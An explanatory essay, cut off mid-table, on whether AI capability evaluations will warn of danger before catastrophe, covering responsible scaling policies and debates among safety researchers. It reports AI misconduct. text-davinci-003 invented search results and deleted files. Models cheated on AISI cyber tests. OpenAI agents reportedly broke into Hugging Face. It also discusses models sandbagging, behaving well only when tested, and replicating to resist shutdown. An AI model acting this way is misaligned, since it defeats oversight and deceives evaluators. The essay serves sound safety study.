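# The premise that AI danger will be detectable before it becomes catastrophic

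## What the premise says and which policies rest on it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test new models for dangerous abilities, and several have published rules that limit what they may do next based on the results. Under such rules, if a model can coach someone through making a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it or stop work until the safeguards exist. These rules are evaluation-triggered policies, meaning company policies or laws under which test results determine when safeguards, limits or a pause must begin.

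Policies of this kind rest on the premise that tests will reveal dangerous AI early enough for people to prevent catastrophe. If the premise is false, a developer can follow all its own rules and still train or release a system that does enormous harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for this kind of testing. The harms it considered were tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a political upheaval on the scale of a war between states. Some people who worry about AI also include human extinction.

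### One commitment, from threat to response

Developers build these policies from if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has ability X, then either protection Y will be in place or work will stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example at length in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute.

He starts from the threat that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. The model would give that knowledge to anyone with access to it, including people who want to make a weapon.

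Karnofsky derives a threshold from the threat, which he calls a "tripwire". It is the level of capability at which a policy requires a response, where capability means what a model can do when it or its user tries. In this case, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He describes this person as college-educated, with no deep experience in the field and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

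The ideal test of whether a model had reached this level would give one group of such people the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many weapons each group made. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Volunteers might do laboratory work with a pathogen that does not spread between people but poses similar technical difficulties. Or a human expert might act as a future model, advising novices over a chat channel, so that testers learn where novices get stuck and can write automatic tests from the transcripts. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

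The question-based version works because answering the questions is easier than coaching a novice to the end of the job, so a model that answers badly would probably make a poor adviser. A good score shows much less, because the model may be a capable adviser or may have memorised similar questions from its training data.

Even a bad score is reassuring only if it reflects the most the model can do. A model that seems unable to do something may manage it with a different prompt, more tools, a larger computing budget or further training. Testers therefore try such changes to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They can also leave a safety buffer by setting the test to trigger at some distance below the dangerous level.

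If the model has the ability, Karnofsky would let the developer deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

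### What a policy needs the premise to mean

In its weak form, the premise is that some sign of danger will appear somewhere before the first catastrophe. This is easy to believe but not much use to a developer, because a sign that nobody looked for will not trigger any commitment. As an example of how a sign can be missed, Shevlane and colleagues cite OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. Anyone could have found this ability earlier, but a test report from those first months would have left it out.

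A policy triggered by evaluation results works only if the strong version of the premise is true: the tests in use will detect the warning sign in time to prevent a catastrophe, and people will be able to understand what it means.

1. Someone can name the sign in advance. Testers usually look for a precursor capability, a lesser ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Shevlane and colleagues drew up a table of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, manipulation and the ability to spread beyond the developer's control, and called it non-exhaustive. A highly capable model might find a route to harm that is on nobody's list. Karnofsky's partial answer is that some protections, strong security for weights above all, would help against threats that no one has thought of yet.

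2. Testers can draw the ability out. The worry here is the elicitation gap, the difference between what testers got out of a model and what someone could get out of it. Anthropic (2026), in its running log of changes to its policy, acknowledges that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought a substantial shortfall unlikely.

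3. Abilities grow gradually. A test of today's model says something about the next one only if the ability does not leap in between. Shevlane and colleagues recommend forecasting from smaller models, and then concede that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes the forecast much harder.

4. The margin exceeds the time needed to test and respond. The margin is the time between the first usable warning and the point at which harm could become catastrophic. Responding may be the slow part. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open research problem with no guaranteed date for a solution.

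5. People can read the result. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out that a given model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to judge how much doubt is acceptable. That judgement must also persuade people who stand to lose money by acting on it.

6. Testing comes before exposure to the danger. Public release is the obvious moment of exposure, but a company's staff may use a model long before that, and thieves may copy it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals during training, and perhaps before internal use as well. They add that the test can itself be the exposure: a badly managed check of whether a model can spread on its own "could end in actual proliferation".

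The conditions prop one another up, and a toy calculation shows how. Put a model's ability on a single scale. (Nobody has such a scale for weapons advice, but pretend.) Catastrophic harm becomes possible at level $D$, and testers set their alarm at $D - B$, where $B$ is the safety buffer. They underestimate the model by the elicitation gap $g$. When the alarm goes off, then, the true ability already stands at $D - B + g$, and a distance of only $B - g$ remains. If ability grows by $r$ a month, that distance lasts $(B - g)/r$ months. A developer that tests every $\tau$ months may lose up to $\tau$ of them before anyone looks. In the worst case the policy works only if

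$$\frac{B - g}{r} - \tau > t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

where the left side is the margin and the right side is the time that testing and responding take.

If the buffer equals twelve months of progress, the elicitation gap equals four, and tests run every six months, two months remain to finish the tests and build the safeguards. If progress then doubles in speed, the eight months left after subtracting the gap shrink to four, and the model can reach the dangerous level two months before the next test. If ability jumps, there is no steady $r$ to put into the formula, and the calculation is useless.

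Anthropic made such a trade in October 2024, when it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation, accepting a larger $\tau$ for a smaller $g$. Its first policy had mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company now reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It also had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence, and relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, which means that a buffer meant to protect against surprises depended on there being no large ones.

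### Danger also depends on goals

The six conditions are about what a model can do. That covers much of the risk from misuse, because the human user supplies the bad intention. But a model could also do harm because of its own propensities, meaning what it tends to do when left to choose. Misaligned goals, which are goals its developers did not intend, would show up in those propensities. A model with bad goals may be unsafe no matter who uses it, even if an equally capable model with harmless goals may be safe with careful users.

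As a shortcut, Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it were misused or misaligned. A developer who makes this assumption only has to measure capability, which is a large part of why the policies concentrate on it.

The shortcut works well while models stay below the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer will usually want to use the model anyway, and must then show that it will behave. Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of this to be the hardest to build. A chatbot's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. A model that can tell a test from real use could deliberately behave well during the test. It might also hide an ability, so a model's goals can make capability tests unreliable too.

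### Where the policies came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and 20 colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a handful of non-profits published a paper on testing models for danger. They argued that before a large training run, a developer should test weaker models for early warning signs and try to forecast the larger model's results. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay the run, or pause it if it has already begun. The researchers also said that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and listed too much trust in test results among its dangers.

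That September, ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, gave the idea its best-known form, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which is a developer's published set of if-then commitments. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists five things a good RSP should settle: which observed abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections are needed to contain the risk, how the developer will catch the early signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. METR credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the May paper's 21 authors.

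METR hoped that the idea would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Development would halt if the dangerous abilities appeared and continue if they did not. Both camps would get what they think the facts call for, METR wrote, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" On the same page, it acknowledged that the science was very new and that it was "not assured" that anyone could build measures that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A month later, METR edited the text because some readers worried that it would be read as calling RSPs a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

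Anthropic had published the first version of its own policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. The policy defined levels of capability and required a set of protections for each. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

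OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. After accounting for safeguards, OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named "Critical Capability Levels" and described a range of protections, but according to Karnofsky, the company would decide case by case which protections each level required. By then, sixteen companies had said they would set up broadly similar frameworks.

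### Which policies still use thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that rest on this premise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. However, the company now says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model at the Critical level for cyberattack in September 2026. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the 2025 text did not yet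 specify the responses to Critical thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed thresholds for the whole industry, though so far they are not binding. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested a mix of tests as common benchmarks, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text.

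GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, though a legislature can borrow their approach without writing a capability threshold into the statute. The New York act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. In California, a developer's own policy can already differ from its legal duties. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, which Anthropic addresses in a separate compliance framework, while its RSP uses the term in its plain meaning.

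## Why moderates expect a warning

The people who argued for these policies in 2023 thought AI was risky. Paul Christiano wrote that October that developers understood too little to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and lacked the security and internal controls even to train them safely. Holden Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if such systems arrived soon and on the current course. Both still thought a policy built on tests could do a lot of good.

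Christiano is a typical moderate. Moderates take catastrophic risk seriously but think people can probably work out, step by step, how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, which is called alignment. Karnofsky was less sure of that but backed the same policies.

Moderates expect a warning for four main reasons. Models improve in steps small enough to test. Weaker versions of a dangerous ability come before the full one. Developers have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do. People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on a test.

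### A model fails at a small task

Beth Barnes, who ran METR when it was still called ARC Evals, explained in a 2023 talk why she expected weaker versions of dangerous abilities to come first. Her team had chosen to watch for whether a model could, with extra training if necessary, copy itself to new servers, acquire money and other resources, and keep people from shutting it down. Many of the routes to catastrophe that the team could imagine include a stage like this. This ability also looked easier than those that would come later. Well before a model can redesign itself into something far more powerful, it ought to be able to make a small edit to its own code without breaking anything.

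The testers asked text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable models open to the public, to make a small edit to a short program. The program let the model run commands on a server and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself. The edit was meant to make the program tell the model how much room remained in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The model divided the job up sensibly and searched the code for the relevant passage. The search found nothing, but the model reported matches and passed an invented summary of them to the copy that had delegated the search. It also tended to delete all the files on the server.

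The failure was reassuring about text-davinci-003, but how the model failed matters more for the premise. Barnes said that a few years earlier, it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself. Now a tester could picture a model that completes the first three steps and fails at the fourth. Barnes also wanted people to correct a model's mistakes by hand and see whether it then finished the task or ran into five new problems, which gives a rough idea of how far the model still has to go.

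If dangerous abilities generally arrive this way, people can specify a warning sign in advance, and there is some margin between the sign and the harm. Barnes acknowledged that her test would miss some dangers. For example, a model with deep knowledge of biology might help someone build a weapon even if it were very bad at running a server.

### Small steps and abilities that rise together

A test covers only the model tested, so the steps between models have to be small. Barnes pointed out that developers can save copies of a model during training, which lets testers go back and examine the period when an ability appeared. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months, even during a training run. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft that policy,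 thought that progress "only has to be marginally continuous" for such a schedule to work.

Small steps directly support the condition that abilities grow gradually. Testing during training also helps meet the condition that testing comes before exposure to the danger, at least where the exposure is a public release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the policies that December in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, did not think it safe to assume that the steps would stay small, and researchers still dispute whether abilities will jump suddenly.

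Hubinger had another reason not to worry much about which ability to test. He expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so measuring any of them would do, and if they turned out not to be, testers would notice and could change course. This is probably the best support anyone offered for the condition that someone can name the sign in advance, because a threat missing from everyone's list would tend to appear alongside one that was on it. Hubinger himself pointed out the drawback that correlated abilities may all appear at once. A developer would then have one team responding to warnings about weapons advice and everything else in the same month.

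Developers sell what their models can do, so they pay people to elicit those capabilities. Barnes worried that a technique her team used to get a model to run scams might give a startup the idea for a product. But this overlap between commercial work and safety testing also helps testers, because much of the work of turning a model into a useful agent also helps show whether it could be dangerous.

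Developers have little commercial reason to find out how well a model can advise on nerve agents, because nobody sells that advice. A developer that must pause after a bad result also has a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic's first policy included rules meant to make up for this. According to *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, and Barnes singled out that rule and the allowance of $1,000 in computing costs per task as strong points. She still saw perhaps one chance in a thousand that better tools and training could overcome the key limitations of existing models. She wrote that if she ran the world, she would not be scaling models up.

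### Hubinger's argument for gating now

Ability tests cannot establish whether a capable model is trustworthy, and Hubinger built his argument around this gap. He complained that people who called for a pause in 2023 rarely said what should end it. He called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) "pauses done right" because a good one specifies both when to stop and when to resume.

In his plan, developers promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain levels of ability, and to resume only when they meet set safety targets. While models are weak, the case for their safety rests almost entirely on capability tests, because a model that could not seize power if it tried does not pose that danger, whatever its goals. For models that might be able to seize power, the policies openly leave the required evidence of safety unspecified, because nobody yet knows what it would be. Meanwhile,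 governments turn the policies into law.

With luck, researchers will have learned to test whether a developer understands a model's inner workings well enough to rule out that it is only pretending to be aligned by the time this test is needed. If they have not, developers will stay blocked, and money will move from building larger models to the research that would unblock them.

Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, without claiming it would happen by default. He did think the politics were favourable, because companies give up possible future profits more readily than current ones, and once most of an industry has adopted a standard, a government can easily justify forcing the rest to follow.

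Several readers thought the blank was the whole problem. One compared the plan with neuroscience research on attention, where people measure reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen. They publish for years but admit in private that they have no idea what attention is. The reader feared that AI developers under pressure to produce numbers would fill the blank with whatever they could already measure. Hubinger answered that he was asking for concrete tests only of abilities, where such tests exist, and that every account of success has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem.

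Another reader disputed Hubinger's claim that effective capability testing, one half of the plan, was mostly a solved problem in theory. The reader replied that testers can use only the elicitation methods they have at the time, while a model outside the lab is exposed to every method people invent afterwards. This objection is strongest for models whose weights have been stolen or published. A developer that still controls the weights can withdraw the model when someone finds a better method, provided it hears about the method before anyone does serious harm.

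### Karnofsky's argument for a conditional stop

Karnofsky disclosed at the start of his October 2023 essay that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is relevant because his argument would let both companies carry on for now.

The argument is odd coming from an interested party, though, because he began by saying that if the whole world shared his view of the risks, it would pause work on more capable general AI, on the chips most useful for training it and on the algorithms that speed it up. The pause would end when scientists could see how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and might resume soon afterwards. He thought the right amount of stopping and starting could add up to decades.

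He did not campaign for this, because he expected the result to be something weaker. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to the others. If a law banned large training runs but did not restrict chips or algorithms, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. A poorly enforced ban might drive careful people out of the field and leave it to less careful ones. He thought a moratorium in American law with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He expected a moratorium to be bad if it was an executive order that the next administration would likely cancel, with spotty enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement.

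A conditional stop could attract a much larger coalition. Like METR, Karnofsky hoped to win over people who find the danger far-fetched. He also hoped to attract people who think safety research will keep pace and people who mainly want the United States to stay ahead. Barnes had similarly argued that the less danger a company expects, the less it will think it is giving up by promising to stop.

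This consideration supports the condition that people can interpret the result, because the parties agree on what a result will mean before anyone knows whom it will hurt. The support is limited because agreeing on a threshold does not settle whether an unclear result has crossed it, and because Karnofsky later changed his mind about how much such commitments can achieve.

One critic at the time pointed out that the "compromise" was only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky, and left out everyone who was more worried. Karnofsky agreed that this was what he meant, and said he thought that, given the state of opinion, a deal with people who wanted less caution was the most likely to achieve anything. Another critic replied that a middle ground is not obviously the right goal when someone's work has a substantial chance of killing you.

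Karnofsky's ideal pause also depends on the premise. He wanted no one to resume scaling until the science was good enough to catch early warning signs quickly. Under a responsible scaling policy (RSP), developers keep scaling while that science is still rough.

### The tenfold claim

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut risk by perhaps a factor of ten. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before anything catastrophic happened, and thought that realistic requirements would then lead people either to manage the danger or to pause. Such evidence would also make a pause easier to achieve. He wrote that the next threshold in Anthropic's policy had a well over 90 percent chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe.

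It helps to split the claim in two. Take only the futures that would end in catastrophe without the policy. Let $d$ be the chance that a warning comes in time, and let $m$ be the chance that people who have been warned manage the danger or stop. The share of the risk that remains is then

$$1 - d\,m$$

A tenfold cut requires $d\,m$ to reach 0.9. If warnings come in time in exactly 90 percent of cases, the response can never fail.

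Christiano explained in a reply that his figure was the chance of getting the evidence before a catastrophe, *given* a very good implementation, by which he meant international regulation and not just company promises. That assumption sets $m$ close to 1, so his figure is mainly a claim about $d$, which is the premise. He was pessimistic about $m$ in the real world. He thought the risks looked extremely difficult to manage even after they had appeared, and that almost all of the danger came from failing to manage them.

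A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that most of the variation in how AI turns out comes from how hard alignment is. The commenter thought that even nearly perfect tests would lead to a pause of a few years at most, and that it would be quite a coincidence if alignment were just hard enough for those years to change the outcome. The commenter first estimated a factor of about 1.15, then raised it to 1.25 after someone else pointed to the large effects that regulation may have had on nuclear power and medicines. With perfect warnings ($d = 1$), a factor of 1.25 means that $m$ is 0.2, so a person can accept the premise completely and still think that the policy removes only a fifth of the risk.

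Christiano answered that if safety concerns had halted a $10 trillion industry for years, people would be making more than an ordinary effort, and he saw roughly a thousandfold difference between a low effort and a high one. He also argued that testing standards need only return "unsafe" in more than 90 percent of the cases that really are unsafe, rather than reliably sort safe systems from unsafe ones. The commenter thought 90 percent was too low and noted that a higher threshold would require a longer pause. To the commenter, their largest disagreement seemed to be about how much a thousandfold effort and a pause of many years could achieve.

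The tenfold figure also leaves out some dangers. Christiano had elsewhere given a 15 percent chance that humanity would ruin its future in some other way during a period of very fast change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. When a reader asked whether an RSP would also reduce that risk, he said he did not think it could.

Another defender, debating the critic Oliver Habryka in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* in 2023, thought a fivefold cut was more realistic. He thought people understood reasonably well how to tell whether using a given model would be existentially dangerous, though he said he was not overwhelmingly confident. He believed that if developers scaled up by a quarter of a GPT generation at a time, testers could build an alarm that would go off while the chance of catastrophe was still below 1 percent.

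Habryka accepted something like this for a system picked at random, but not for one that a company had kept adjusting until it passed, with billions of dollars depending on the result. The defender conceded that tests for when to go ahead again are "very tricky" and said he was claiming only that tests could rule out danger while models were still weak. Habryka also said he fully expected plenty of evidence of misaligned systems within a few years, but when he asked people what they would do with it, surprisingly few had an answer.

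Events since then bear mostly on $m$, and they support Christiano's pessimism more than his numerical estimate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve such policies and found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell what a company would do or whether it had done it. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18 percent.

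Habryka's opponent has also become more cynical. In a later review of *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, he wrote that companies probably will not pause on their own, so the hope is that voluntary policies will build consensus and motivate people to develop safeguards.

### If alignment is nearly hopeless

The case is coherent for someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard. After a warning, developers slow down or stop, and far more people work on the problem, with the dangerous models available to study. Barnes hoped that testing would gain about a year at a point when the models themselves could help with alignment research. If an extra year and much more effort can solve the problem, then $m$ is high and most of the policy's value depends on getting the warning.

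Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting progress towards smarter-than-human AI indefinitely, gave the pessimist's reply that same month in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He called tests "at least harmless" and thought they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He also welcomed companies writing down when they would pause, as a first step. But he wanted to reverse the default, so that developers would stay where they were unless they could point to agreed signs that they really needed to go further.

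Soares then asked what happens after the warning. Suppose the tests trigger one, the leading companies announce that they cannot proceed safely, and small research groups are close behind them. A moderate expects the companies to fix the problem during the pause. Soares did not, and he doubted that companies or regulators could tell real progress on alignment from apparent progress. In his view, the only useful response to a warning is a lasting stop, which requires limits on computing power, monitoring of chips and a plan for when the warning comes. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) provides none of these by itself.

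Christiano estimated that if nobody could solve the problem, a good enough understanding of the risk would give perhaps a 50 percent chance of holding off AI development for many years, until other technologies or institutions changed the situation. On that estimate, even perfect warnings would only halve the risk, so a pessimist who starts at 95 percent would end up at about 48.

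## Choosing the sign to test for

All of these estimates concern what happens once a warning arrives. Before that, testers have to decide what would count as a warning.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what each step of the usual procedure assumes. Both authors work at MIRI, but someone with more moderate views on AI risk could accept most of the list.

### From a threat to a test

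Suppose a developer worries that a future model could take over a company's computer network without human help. The developer adds this to its list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then names a precursor capability that should appear sooner, such as getting partway through such an attack. Its staff build a proxy task for that capability, perhaps an attack on an artificial network that holds nobody's data, and try hard to get the current model to complete it. If the model gets far enough, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions.

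Testers need the precursor because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Once a model exists, they can build a proxy for the dangerous ability itself. Barnett and Thiergart quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that until the company trains a model, predicting its abilities is "like a fun guessing game for us".

A developer who relies on the list of threats assumes that it includes every route to harm that the model could find. Choosing a precursor to test for also assumes that the model will gain that ability before the dangerous one. If it doesn't, the developer may train a dangerous model without any warning from the test. Some orderings look safe, such as a model probably managing basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart know of no good method for establishing that one ability must come before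 another, and they think nobody can rigorously justify the assumption at present. The precursor also has to appear early enough to leave the developer time to act.

To forecast the next model, testers would also need to track everything that improves models, including data, algorithms and computing power, and have a method for turning those inputs into predictions. The natural way to earn trust in such a method is a record of correct forecasts. Nobody had such a record in 2024, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before a dangerous model arrives.

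### Human attackers and AI acting on its own

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend several of these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Testers then have to find the routes to harm that malicious people could find, and they can bring in experts who know the subject at least as well as the attackers do. They can also gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training and training it further on the task, while the public gets only monitored access. Attackers with a state's resources would still be hard to match. Barnett and Thiergart think the study of threats is too young to support the assumption for future models, even in cases of misuse.

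Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful about an AI acting on its own. It might find a way to cause harm that no human has thought of, or use a method so unlike a human's that it doesn't need the skill the proxy measures. Testers would also have to draw out nearly everything the model can do, because it would no longer be enough to draw out more than a human attacker could. The model might even underperform on purpose. They see no way to justify assuming that testers have covered every threat from future autonomous systems.

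There is some evidence that human intuitions about difficulty transfer badly to AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested leading models since 2023, warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A tester who relies on human experience to decide which skill must come first could get the order wrong.

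The objection has less force while models are weak. A model that cannot keep track of a long job will probably fail at an ingenious plan as well as a familiar one, so a test of general ability gives some protection against threats that nobody listed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers behind the leaders, sometimes allows a developer to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of another model that testers have already examined. A company whose model is the most capable in the world cannot use this argument.

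Misuse and autonomy may also become harder to tell apart as models improve. If a malicious user asks a model to devise the whole plan, the model can produce a route that no human attacker would have found. Testers then face the harder problem, even though a person is still in charge.

Barnett and Thiergart would keep running the tests, but they object to using the results as proof of safety when the assumptions are unsupported. Under their proposal, regulators would make developers publish the assumptions behind each safety argument and defend them to outside experts, except where publication would alert attackers to a new threat. Development would halt if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the defence of the assumptions was inadequate. They think much of this defence cannot yet be given for autonomous AI, so in that area the proposal comes close to requiring a halt now for any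 developer whose safety case depends on such tests.

### What a pass or a fail can show

A developer can conclude from a model's failure at a proxy task that it lacks the dangerous ability only if any model with that ability would have passed. METR's draft builds this requirement into its procedure by having testers look for tasks that seem prerequisite to the dangerous ability, then show that the model cannot do them, even after the kind of effort that an attacker with the model's weights and code might make.

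Passing a proxy test is alarming only if nearly every model that passes could also do the dangerous task. An easy test can therefore be excellent for ruling out weak models but nearly useless for identifying dangerous ones, because many harmless models pass it too.

Probabilities make this clearer. Let $q$ be the chance, before the test, that a model has the dangerous ability. Let $s$ be the chance that a model with the ability passes the proxy, and $f$ the chance that a model without it passes. Bayes' rule then gives

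$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

In an invented example, the starting chance $q$ is 10 percent, and 95 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass an easy proxy. A fail cuts the chance of danger to about 1 percent, while a pass raises it only to about 17 percent. If there is another route to the dangerous ability, so that only 60 percent of dangerous models would pass, a fail leaves the chance at about 8 percent, and the developer has learned almost nothing. If the testers instead build a much harder proxy, which 95 percent of dangerous models but only 5 percent of harmless ones would pass, a pass raises the chance to about 68 percent.

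Under METR's draft, developers publish two sets of scores that correspond roughly to these two uses. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the "early warning thresholds" lacks the dangerous ability. The "hazardous capability indicators" are the developer's best estimate of how a model would score if it had the ability. A score between the two gives little evidence about whether the model has it.

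Real tests have shown both kinds of error. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the parts that involved ordinary office computing. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

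A model may pass a test without doing the task as intended. AISI found that models cheated on its cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If testers miss the cheating, they may credit the model with an ability it does not have.

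### Tripwires and the hardest tests

By late 2024, developers had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing such tripwires. He looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon and that carried either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Protections against these abilities also had to be hard to build, because a developer can add easy ones as soon as the risk looks plausible. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, since banks could respond to early cases and limit the losses.

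He arrived at six candidates. Two are coaching a non-expert through making a basic chemical or biological weapon, and raising a moderately resourced state programme for such weapons to the level of top experts. Two others concern cyberattack, one concerns much cheaper mass persuasion, and the last is automating AI research.

Karnofsky left some dangers off the list because he thought another threshold would give early warning of them. For example, he suggested that models may learn to automate AI research before they can automate research in fields such as robotics. Developers badly want to automate AI research, its experiments give quick feedback, and little of the work is physical. These are sensible reasons to expect that order, but they do not establish that automating AI research is necessary for automating research in the other fields, which is what Barnett and Thiergart would ask for.

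For each threshold he also sketched a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For weapons advice, the model might guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For the state programme, he pointed to the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. For cyberattack, experts would use the model's help to attempt difficult attacks on consenting organisations.

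A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled test does not guarantee success outside it. But the developer would have no harder practical test to run. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and add the protections, however costly.

Such tests are rare because they are slow and expensive. Testers must recruit people with the right background and give them time to attempt the work, or persuade an organisation to let experts attack it. A realistic piece of AI research may take months and use a lot of computing power. But persuasion experiments can be fairly quick and cheap, and AISI has run internal laboratory studies in which novices had help from a model. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were far easier than the dangerous task.

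He thought cheaper tests were adequate as long as models failed them. Designers of these tests can use the limit eval as a target by asking whether a model would have to pass the cheap test in order to pass the harder limit eval. Once models start passing the cheap tests, a developer needs the limit eval itself, which is expensive and may not be ready.

### A simulated network attack

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, weaker signs did come first. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and a model gets credit for partial progress.

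*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. The table combines results from that study with results from AISI's April and May 2026 reports. The budget is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Averages can be compared fairly only when the budget is the same.

| Model | Token budget per attempt | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
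|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
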